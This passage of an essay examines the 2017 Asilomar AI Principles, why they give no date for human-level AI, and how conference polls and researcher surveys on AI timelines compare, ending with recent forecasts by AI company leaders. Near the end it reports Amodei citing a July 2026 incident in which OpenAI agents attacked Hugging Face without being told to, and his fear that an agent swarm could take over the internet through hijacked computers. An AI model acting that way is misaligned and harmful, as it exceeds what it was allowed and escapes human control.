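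The nine invented answers used earlier to explain the San Juan poll show how far into the future they might have had to go. The answers were 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2045, 2055, 2075, 2215 and 2515.

| "At least as likely as not by ..." | Supporters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| 2055 | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| 2100 | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| 2215 | 8 of 9 | 89% |
| 2515 | 9 of 9 | 100% |

In this example, only 2515 passes. The group could also agree that human-level AI will probably not exist by 2029, since everyone's 50% year is later. Its official position would then be that the 50% year lies between 2030 and 2515, a range too wide to help anyone plan.

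The actual answers may have been less spread out, but the FAQ suggests the problem was real. "Most" AI researchers in San Juan thought human-level AI was more likely than not this century. If "most" meant 75%, even a principle naming 2100 would have failed under the Asilomar rule. The voters at Asilomar also included economists, lawyers and others, who may have had different views about dates.

A principle with a lower probability would have been more likely to pass. If each of the nine thinks that human-level AI has a constant chance of arriving each year from January 2017, the person who answered 2515 gives it about a 6% chance by 2060, and the person who answered 2215 gives it 14%. All nine could support "at least a 5% chance by 2060", but only eight could support "at least a 10% chance", and 89% is just short of the required 90%. Someone as certain as Rodney Brooks that human-level AI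 is far off would probably reject both. In the research priorities document, Russell and colleagues had avoided this problem by writing "non-negligible" instead of a percentage.

This explanation is an inference. The organisers came closest to giving a reason when they said after the conference that a major change was coming "over unknown timescales". The voting rule can't be the whole explanation, because the 2015 letter had no such rule and still contained no date. A letter has a milder version of the same problem, since people who disagree with a date can refuse to sign. If the organisers wanted LeCun and Musk on the same list, a date would have made that harder.

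The purpose of the principles also helps explain the missing date. The organisers started from opinions about how people should manage AI, and most of the 23 principles are about what somebody should do. A forecast would have looked out of place, and perhaps nobody suggested one. But the principles could have included a deadline. For example, the attendees could have called on governments to agree on safety standards by 2025 without predicting when human-level AI would arrive. They would then have had to agree on how urgent the work was, which depends partly on when they expected the danger.

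### Objections to the wording

Weld signed the principles but was "a little bit torn". In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he agreed with principle 19 because, as a scientist, he opposed any unjustified assumptions. The principle still bothered him because it seemed to imply an immediate danger that AI would become superhuman in general "very soon". He said that a number of people at the meeting held this view. This is some evidence that short timelines had support at Asilomar, although he did not say how many people he meant or what "very soon" meant to them.

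He had a similar reaction to principle 21. He was happy to endorse planning for risks, but he thought the principle implied that AI had a significant probability of posing an existential risk. He thought this implication would distract people from more urgent problems, including job losses and terrorists' use of AI.

Read literally, neither principle implies that superintelligence is close. But a warning can suggest more than it states, as a "Beware of the bull" sign suggests that there is a bull in the field. The attendees adopted a warning against underestimating AI but none against overestimating it, so Weld's reading was reasonable. Adding "though this may take centuries" would have met his objection, but the people who expected superhuman AI very soon might then have voted no. Because the principles gave no date, readers could assume their own, and Weld disliked the one he thought others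 would assume.

Weld also expected computers to be superhuman at many specific tasks long before they had general intelligence. He thought the immediate danger depended less on a system's intelligence than on what it had the power to do. AlphaGo could not hurt anyone, but a far less intelligent automated system lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. If he was right, developers need to constrain powerful automated systems well before human-level AI arrives, and much of the safety work is urgent whichever forecast is correct.

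Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defended principle 19. In *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (Conn, 2017), he noted that cryptography researchers normally plan for the worst case and argued that people working on AI safety should likewise assume AI will become "maximally capable". "If we are wrong," he said, "we will still be in great shape."

Yampolskiy's rule is stronger than the principle he was defending, because it assumes that AI has no upper limits, while the principle only avoids strong assumptions about them. Cryptographers limit their worst case. They may assume that an attacker knows exactly how a code works and owns a great many computers, but not that the attacker can guess every key at once, because no practical code would survive that. If safety researchers assumed an AI with no limits, they would have nothing to test a design against.

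Preparing for the worst also takes money and time. If AI turns out to be less capable than Yampolskiy feared, people will be in great shape only if the preparations did not take too much away from the problems that worried Weld. A modest research programme probably would not take too much, but halting all AI development might. Yampolskiy thought it "impossible to over-prepare" for human-level AI, so he would have given up much more to prepare than Weld would.

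The two men disagreed more about priorities than about the text, which both signed. Weld applauded research on the problems of general AI but wanted more attention to nearer dangers. Their agreement on principle 19 is therefore weak evidence of how much money or effort either would have devoted to superintelligence.

Critics also objected that undated principles bind nobody. Gizmodo Australia pointed out that the list did not provide for enforcement or updating, and that developers could violate it without consequences. The organisers called the principles "aspirational goals". Weld asked what force the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons could have, since each side can blame the other for racing. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, an essay by a signer of the institute's 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, objects that the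 public would have to trust "technology elites" to resolve the ambiguities reasonably.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, thought some vagueness was useful at this stage. He told Gizmodo Australia that he hoped people would interpret "beneficial intelligence" in many ways, as long as developers thought about the consequences of their work. Lin argued that norms can influence behaviour even without legal penalties. But he told Conn that, although norms were much better than nothing, people would be "in for a rough ride" if they relied on them as the main defence.

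A date would not have made the principles enforceable. A rule that took effect in 2045 would come too late if the danger came in 2035. An undated rule can bind people if it specifies what triggers it, who must act and what they must do. Principle 22 has a rough trigger, the design of a system that could rapidly improve or copy itself, but it does not specify who decides when a system qualifies or what counts as "strict" measures.

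A 1975 conference at Asilomar produced rules with more force. About 140 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists met to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. As Blue and Hogan describe, the attendees recommended physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. Unlike the AI researchers of 2017, the biologists were dealing with a technique that already existed, so they could specify precautions for particular experiments without first agreeing on when those experiments would become possible.

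Blue and Hogan's broader complaint about both conferences is that experts who meet by invitation and then announce principles get to define the public debate before the public has taken part. They argue that the AI principles promote longtermism, a movement concerned with protecting people in the distant future, and assume that superintelligence will come. The text supports only part of this. According to principle 19, there is no consensus about AI's limits, and principle 23 sets terms for superintelligence without predicting it. But five of the 23 principles concern long-term issues, and the organisers chose whom to invite and which subjects to start from, so they could influence what people worried about without making a forecast.

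### Later uses of the principles

California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 with a resolution, ACR 215, that passed both houses without a "no" vote. In June 2023, Assembly Member Hoover introduced a nearly identical one, ACR 96. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) notes that the principles are not legally binding. It says that more than six years amounted to "several lifetimes" in technology, but that the principles were as relevant as ever. That claim would have been harder to make if the list had included a forecast, because the legislature would have had to decide whether the forecast still held.

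ACR 96 adds only a vague time scale, describing AI as poised to disrupt fields such as healthcare, law and finance "in the coming decades". It expresses the legislature's support for the principles as "guiding values" and orders only that the Chief Clerk send copies to the resolution's author.

Sources differ on whether ACR 96 passed. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024. A copy of the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) shows only that the resolution went to a judiciary committee in August 2023. California's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November 2024, so AGORA's date may be the end of the session rather than the date of a vote.

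The Future of Life Institute returned to the principles in March 2023, when it published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to Blue and Hogan, the institute quoted principle 20 in the letter and complained that the planning and management it called for were not happening. The six months were the length of the pause, not a forecast. The letter's threshold was more concrete than principle 22's because developers could compare new systems with GPT-4, which already existed. People could support the pause without agreeing on when human-level AI would arrive.

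The Future of Life Institute also released the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Instead of a time limit, it sets two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's website counts more than 134,000 signatures. The statement is much stricter than principle 23, under which developers could proceed if they served widely shared ideals and all of humanity. At Asilomar, a minority of just over 10% could keep a sentence out of the principles. If "broad scientific consensus" also required 90% agreement, a minority of that size could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

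The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026) is unrelated to the 23 principles of 2017. It came from a conference held at the same site on 8 and 9 April 2026, and the conference secretariat adopted its principles after discussions among more than 100 experts. A mention of "the Asilomar principles" from April 2026 or later could therefore refer to either list.

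## The polls beside surveys of AI researchers

The median year by which attendees gave human-level AI a 50% chance was 2045 or 2055 in San Juan, depending on the source, and 2047 at Asilomar. Surveys from the same decade with published methods gave years from 2040 to 2138. The conference medians fall within that range, but it is wide enough to include almost any answer. Both 2061 and 2138 come from one survey, which asked some researchers about tasks and others about occupations, and this difference in wording changed the answer by 77 years. Apart from 2138, the surveys' years are all between 2040 and 2061, within 16 years of the conference medians.

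### Four surveys and an older vote

The Future of Humanity Institute ran a similar poll at its own Winter Intelligence conference on 16 January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) printed the whole questionnaire in *Machine Intelligence Survey*. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that can substitute for people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The estimates assumed that no global catastrophe would halt progress, and respondents could answer "never".

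The organisers got 35 forms back, a response rate of about 41%. The median years for human-level AI were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. For the 50% estimate, the middle half of the answers lay between 2040 and 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two people thought it was impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt", because the respondents were few, had chosen to attend, and included visiting groups whose members presumably shared views.

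Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a larger survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every person in most professions within two years of reaching that point, and within thirty.

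| Group | Replies | 50% year | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
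| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The combined median of 2040 is the same as the AGI conferences' median, although only 42% of the replies came from those conferences. This can happen if many people in every group choose the same round year. The 170 replies probably came from fewer than 170 people, since Müller and Bostrom counted anyone in two groups twice. They excluded the seven people who answered "never" from the 50% median.

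Müller and Bostrom also published the results of an older conference vote, which shows that conference polls do not always favour early dates. In 2006, attendees at AI@50, a meeting at Dartmouth College that included many prominent AI researchers, used wireless devices to vote on the earliest date by which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". The other 19% expected it within fifty years.

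Oren Etzioni, later a panellist at Asilomar, thought that Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent a question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honours for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows replied, or 41%:

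- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that his survey had not asked about threats. Müller and Bostrom's survey had asked about them, and more than half of the most cited authors who replied saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was still worried. He and Dafoe also wrote that Etzioni's results could have supported the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

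Etzioni's survey does not conflict with Müller and Bostrom's. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of human-level AI, so most of Etzioni's could be expected to choose "more than 25 years" for superintelligence. The median Asilomar attendee, whose 50% year was 2047, would have chosen the same answer, because 25 years from March 2016 is 2041. The answer also covers much later dates, such as 2500. Etzioni's question is better evidence of how many fellows expected superintelligence soon or never. None expected it within ten years, and a quarter chose "never".

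For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited everyone who had presented a paper at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 (21%) replied. They collected the answers in May and June 2016, about seven months before Asilomar. The Future of Life Institute was among their funders. Most respondents estimated when machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and overall they gave a 50% chance within 45 years. A smaller group estimated when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and overall they gave a 50% chance within 122 years.

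Grace and colleagues calculated these figures by fitting a smooth curve to each person's probabilities, averaging the curves and finding the year in which the average reached 50%, so they are not median answers. A few people who expect a very long wait can make that year much later. For occupations, the median answer was 100 years, against 122 from the averaged curves. Some of that difference may come from the paper's averaging over two ways of asking for a date, but comparing 2061 directly with a conference median probably exaggerates how much the two groups disagreed.

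| Poll or survey | Replies | What machines must do | Result | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 | Over 50 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, January 2011 | 35 (41%) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 | 39 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | About 27 |
| San Juan, January 2015 | Not published | Human-level AI | 2045 or 2055 | 30 or 40 |
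| Etzioni, March 2016 | 80 (41%) | Superintelligence | After 2041 | Over 25 |
| Grace and colleagues, mid-2016 | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| The same survey, smaller group | Part of the 352 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2138 | 122 |
| Asilomar, January 2017 | Not published | Human-level AI | 2047 | 30 |

The AI@50 and Etzioni rows show the category that contains the median answer. Respondents in those two surveys chose a date without giving a probability for it.

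### Differences in who answered

Müller and Bostrom gave every group the same questionnaire, so wording cannot explain why the median at the AGI conferences was ten years earlier than the median among the most cited authors. Most people who attend a conference on AGI believe that AGI is worth pursuing directly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this selection bias as a general weakness of expert surveys, which may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

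The groups differed even more about takeoff. Participants in the AGI conferences gave a median 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI, while the most cited authors gave 50%. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a median 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of reaching human level. Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. The common answer on the Asilomar panel was that superintelligence would take "years", which is faster than many researchers expected unless the panellists meant twenty or thirty years.

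Etzioni's survey of fellows also makes the panel's unanimity seem more surprising. If 75% of a group think superintelligence will arrive at some point, nine people chosen at random from it will all think so only about one time in thirteen.

Forecasts can depend more on where people come from than on which conference they attend. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Asilomar's attendees were mostly American or European, so on nationality alone their median should have been later than the survey's 2061, but it was fourteen years earlier. Something else about the guest list or the question must have more than offset the effect of nationality.

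The choice of whom to invite can change a poll's median, as an invented example shows. Suppose some of the people in a room work for companies that are trying to build human-level AI, and their 50% years are split equally among 2028, 2032, 2037, 2045 and 2060, with a median of 2037. The rest are other researchers, whose 50% years are split equally among 2040, 2050, 2065, 2100 and 2200, with a median of 2065.

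| Share of the room from the companies | Median of the whole room |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2065 |
| 13% | 2065 |
| 20% | 2060 |
| 28% | 2050 |
| 40% | 2050 |
| 60% | 2045 |
| 80% | 2040 |
| 100% | 2037 |

The percentages in the 13% and 28% rows come from the real guest lists. Among university AI researchers and staff of DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Facebook with published biographies, DeepMind and OpenAI staff made up 13% in San Juan and 28% at Asilomar. In the imaginary room, that change makes the median fifteen years earlier. The median moves in jumps because there are only ten possible answers, and the real groups may have differed less than the two imaginary ones. But about half the effect would be enough to produce the whole drop Tegmark reported, from 2055 to 2047.

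AI company staff can have very different expectations from other people. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and employees of the AI company Anthropic whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Of the adults, 39% expected it, compared with 91% of the employees. Over half of the employees also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. AI researchers elsewhere probably fall between the two groups.

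Organisers can also choose guests for their opinions. The Summit on Existential Security polled its attendees in February 2026 and got 59 responses. Critics complained that the organisers had invited people who already agreed. If a guest list favours one view, more replies would measure the guests' opinions more precisely but would not correct that bias.

Surveys that start from a list of authors avoid this problem but can have the opposite one. AI Impacts has repeated its 2016 survey three times, most recently in December 2024, with results published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues. The team received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. They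 warned that the sample probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less in those venues. Since Asilomar had many such researchers, the middle of opinion in the field may lie between the two groups' answers.

Some researchers declined to take part in surveys because they objected to the questions. Thomas Dietterich was on the Asilomar workshop panel about whether people would ever build human-level AI, but he declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of its questions were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey for a similar reason, calling their questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". A reader commenting below Grace's *Survey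 of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15% had replied in 2023, and that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks might not have opened the survey.

Two of the research teams tried to measure this effect. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three then answered. The two from the most cited group named earlier dates than their colleagues, the opposite of what critics feared, but two people are too few to show much. Grace and colleagues compared 406 respondents with 399 researchers who had not responded. The nonrespondents had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and more years in the field (11.1 against 8.6). Neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates a person gave, so this imbalance probably did not matter much. The comparison can't show whether people stayed silent because they found the subject silly, though the invitation email reduced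 that risk by not mentioning the subject. The Future of Life Institute could not have done the same, since researchers knew what the conferences were about when they decided whether to come.

### Differences in wording

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. The forecast date for automating all occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for all tasks, or earlier. In all four of AI Impacts' surveys, it was more than fifty years later.

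| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Portfolio gives 2059 for tasks in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts randomly assigned each person's questions, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. The team behind the 2023 survey wrote that they did not know the cause, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*.

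A Slate Star Codex post on the 2016 results noted that, of all the jobs on the list, researchers expected their own to be the last that machines would take over. Its writer, who disclosed that the survey's lead author was his girlfriend, suggested that researchers knew how complicated AI research was but had only a vague idea of what writing a bestseller involved. The word "occupations" may similarly bring to mind nurses, plumbers and judges, with all the awkward details of their work, while "every task" remains abstract. This could explain why the dates for occupations are later, but not which set of dates is closer to what researchers believe. The writer concluded, more harshly, that AI experts hardly have a strong opinion on the question.

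Grace and colleagues also tested two ways of asking for a date. Some people named the year by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of happening, and others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. According to the paper's regression, people who named a year expected a wait about 29% shorter than people who gave chances, although a person with settled beliefs would give matching answers in either format.

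The Future of Life Institute described surveys like its San Juan poll as asking for the year when the chance reaches 50%, the format that gives earlier dates. If attendees at Asilomar answered the same kind of question and were as sensitive to the format, their estimate of 30 years (2047) would become about 42 years (2059) in the other format. Grace and colleagues averaged the two formats, so the difference in format could explain some of the 14 years between 2047 and their 2061.

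The definition could account for more of the difference. The survey required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including physical tasks such as folding laundry. In his book, Tegmark required machines only to match people, and only at cognitive tasks. Müller and Bostrom set a lower standard still, requiring machines to do most professions as well as a typical person, and got the earliest date. Slate Star Codex also noticed the difference in definitions, but thought the early date was more likely due to the people from the AGI conferences. Restricting Müller and Bostrom's sample to the most cited authors moves the date from 2040 to 2050, which accounts for roughly ten years of the gap. The remaining eleven years, to 2061, would have to come from the definition, the format, the averaging and three years of progress in AI.

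Definitions have become more important as AI has improved. An October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, asked 103 AI researchers about systems that perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. It found that 22.3% thought such AGI already existed, and 66% thought it existed or would within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute used a much stricter definition for its expert panel in April and May of the same year, asking about AI that would be better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. The Cybernews poll is small, and its respondents may not be typical, but the difference between "a wide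 range" and "every" could account for most of that disagreement even if the two groups of respondents were similar.

A careless report can introduce a framing effect after respondents have answered. The institute had also asked its panel about three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to making respondents choose among only these three, which left no accurate option for anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, critics found another problem. The average expert had estimated that 23% of panellists would eventually say the rapid scenario was the closest match, but the report presented this as the probability of rapid progress until the institute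 corrected it. An expert could be sure that progress would be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The published accounts of the San Juan poll may contain a similar change of meaning.

### Differences in the year

The wider surveys give little support to the idea that AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 led researchers to forecast earlier dates. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date for machines doing all tasks barely changed between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019, which gave a 50% chance by 2060 of machines that could do every or almost every task. However, the first of these surveys took place two months after AlphaGo's victory, so they would not show a change of opinion between January 2015 and May 2016.

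Unlike the conference polls, the 2019 survey also included some people who had been asked before. The combined 50% year for researchers who had answered in 2016 rose by fourteen years, from 2062 to 2076, whereas Tegmark reported a drop. The change was not statistically significant, probably because the group was small. The conferences were small too, so chance could easily have produced the eight-year difference between them.

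The large change came after the release of ChatGPT, when the date for all tasks moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts also invited researchers from six venues in 2023, up from two, so the change in respondents may explain some of the thirteen-year shift. By the end of 2024 the date was 2042, or 18 years away, compared with 45 years away in 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises that result in its subtitle as "sooner than we thought". AI Impacts published the answers 21 months after collecting them.

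### Whether attendees deserve more weight

The selective guest list is a source of error, but inviting only researchers with considered opinions could also produce better answers, though fewer of them. Hassabis, Legg and Sutskever ran research at companies trying to build human-level AI and knew about results they had not yet published, while many people in a mass survey had no special reason to think about the subject. In the 2016 survey, 33% of respondents said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about when human-level AI would arrive. The 77-year gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is what one would expect if many respondents made up an answer on the spot.

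The later surveys offer some support for this. In 2023, published authors gave 2047, the year Asilomar attendees had given more than six years earlier. In December 2024 they gave 2042, close to the 2040 that people at the AGI conferences had given in 2012. If the later respondents were better informed because they had seen more of the technology, the early enthusiasts were ahead of their field. But the definitions differ, and the later surveys also record only opinion, so their agreement with the attendees doesn't show that the attendees were accurate.

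Early forecasts from people who have thought hard about AI can also reflect who chooses to study it. People who already believe that human-level AI is close have more reason to study it, join a company building it and accept an invitation to discuss it. The 91% of Anthropic's staff who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may have learned something at work that the public doesn't know, or they may have applied for the job because they already expected something like it, and the survey's figures fit both explanations.

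Track records would show forecasting skill better than job titles do, but few are available. One question on the 2011 conference form asked whether IBM's Watson computer would beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* a month later. The median probability was 64.5%, and Watson won. That forecast was better than a coin toss, but one event provides almost no evidence of a group's skill.

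The Forecasting Research Institute compares its experts with the public and with superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. All three groups predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Knowing the subject or being good at forecasting evidently affects the answer. It is less clear whether expertise in AI adds much for someone who is already a good forecaster, since the superforecasters' median was only two years earlier than the experts'.

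Another reason for caution is that people at an invitation-only meeting have often read the same books and talked to each other, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of 30 attendees have a correlation of 0.2, their average answer is only about as informative as that of four or five independent people. For 352 researchers around the world, with a correlation of 0.02, the equivalent is about 44 independent people. Both correlations are guesses, but they show how the answers of a small group of experts who talk to each other can be less informative than the group's size suggests.

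Even giving the attendees much more weight for their expertise would not change the combined date much. Weighting Asilomar's 2047 and the survey's 2061 equally gives 2054, and giving Asilomar double weight gives about 2052. Keeping the double weight but using the survey's question about occupations instead of its question about tasks gives 2077.

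## The speakers' forecasts and what has happened since

By late 2026 Demis Hassabis expected human-level AI in 2028 or 2029, and Ray Kurzweil still expected it in 2029. Both forecasts are at least sixteen years earlier than the attendee polls' medians. Some Asilomar attendees now run AI companies and say that progress has become fast enough to be dangerous. However, machines still lack some of the abilities that speakers said were missing in 2015 and 2017, and most of the dates in the speakers' forecasts have not arrived yet.

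### Kurzweil and Hassabis

Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI for about 2029 since 1999, according to La República's *Un científico predice una fusión entre la humanidad y la inteligencia artificial* (2026). Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității. Ray Kurzweil spune că oamenii se vor contopi* reports that his 2024 book repeats that date and adds 2045 for the "singularity". By this he means a merger of people and machines, so his 2045 forecast is for a different event than the San Juan median of the same year.

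His reasoning has not changed either. He told the Guardian that people would increase intelligence a millionfold by 2045. That is about twenty doublings, and if they begin in 2029, each would take a little under ten months. This is almost exactly the pace he claimed for computers in 2013, so he probably derived both dates from the same growth curve.

Forecasts based on similar curves have been wrong before. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose graph Richard Sutton showed in San Juan. In 1988 Moravec was confident that exponential growth would produce computers with "humanlike abilities by around 2010". The catalogue lists only failed predictions, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail, but Moravec's error is a reason to doubt that computing power alone determines when human-level AI will arrive.

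Hassabis's public statements about timing have changed a lot. No public record shows him giving a date at either conference, and in 2018 he was still talking about preparing for "the decades to come". His statements since December 2025 are much more specific. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* gives his estimates for December and May, and *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, gives those for April and June. The latest estimate is in a Wall Street Journal profile, which Mint reprinted as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

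| When he spoke | His estimate for AGI | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years away | 2030–2035 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | About 2030 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years away | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years away | 2028–2029 |

The middle of his range was mid-2033 in December 2025 and spring 2029 in October 2026. Some of the earlier figures are uncertain, and The Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* notes that other outlets quote longer estimates from him in early 2026. But even between June and October, the midpoint moved about fourteen months earlier, far more than the four months that had passed.

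Tom's Guide attributes part of Hassabis's confidence to progress with agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. 澎湃新闻 also points to Isomorphic Labs, his drug design company, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. That is weaker evidence, because drug design is one field and the company had not yet begun its first human trial. Hassabis has also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, so he may stress the early end of the range he believes.

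He has not reached an earlier date by lowering the standard for AGI. He told the Journal that AGI must have the full cognitive range of the human brain, a stricter standard than "nearly every" cognitive task. He has also proposed an "Einstein test". In the Free Press Journal's version, developers train a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes a version in which the system has knowledge up to 1901 and must reproduce Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Almost no one would pass either version. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because much less text survives from before 1911 and the system might have had too little to learn from.

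### The attendees who now run AI companies

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman spoke about other subjects at Asilomar. Conn's programme lists Altman on a panel about AI and law, and Suleyman on one about AI automating and augmenting work. Amodei joined a "red-team" panel on what could go wrong with AGI. The Future of Life Institute's biographies list Altman as president of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and Amodei as a research scientist at OpenAI. The conference record contains no dated forecast from any of the three, so their later statements show their current views but not how much those views have changed since the conference.

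Suleyman, who now heads Microsoft's AI division, has given the shortest timeline. According to a headline beside Kahn's (2026) Fortune article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Microsoft's AI chief gives AI 18 months to automate "all white-collar work". If the headline appeared around the same time as the article, in January 2026, the 18 months end in mid-2027. Headlines often drop qualifications, and automating office work is a narrower goal than matching people at every cognitive task.

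Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In January 2025, according to the Free Press Journal, he forecast that AI would outperform nearly everyone at nearly every task in two or three years. A year later, in an essay summarised by the news site Semafor, he wrote that powerful AI could be two years away. January 2028 fits both forecasts, so he has kept roughly the same date, while Hassabis has moved towards it.

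In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. This is the process I. J. Good described in the 1960s, except that people still take part in it. Amodei also cited an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

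He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He also thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. The models were then too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. This supports the objection that some safety research goes better once people can see the design. It doesn't show that the early work was useless, and Amodei had co-written a well-known paper on AI safety problems before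 he came to Asilomar.

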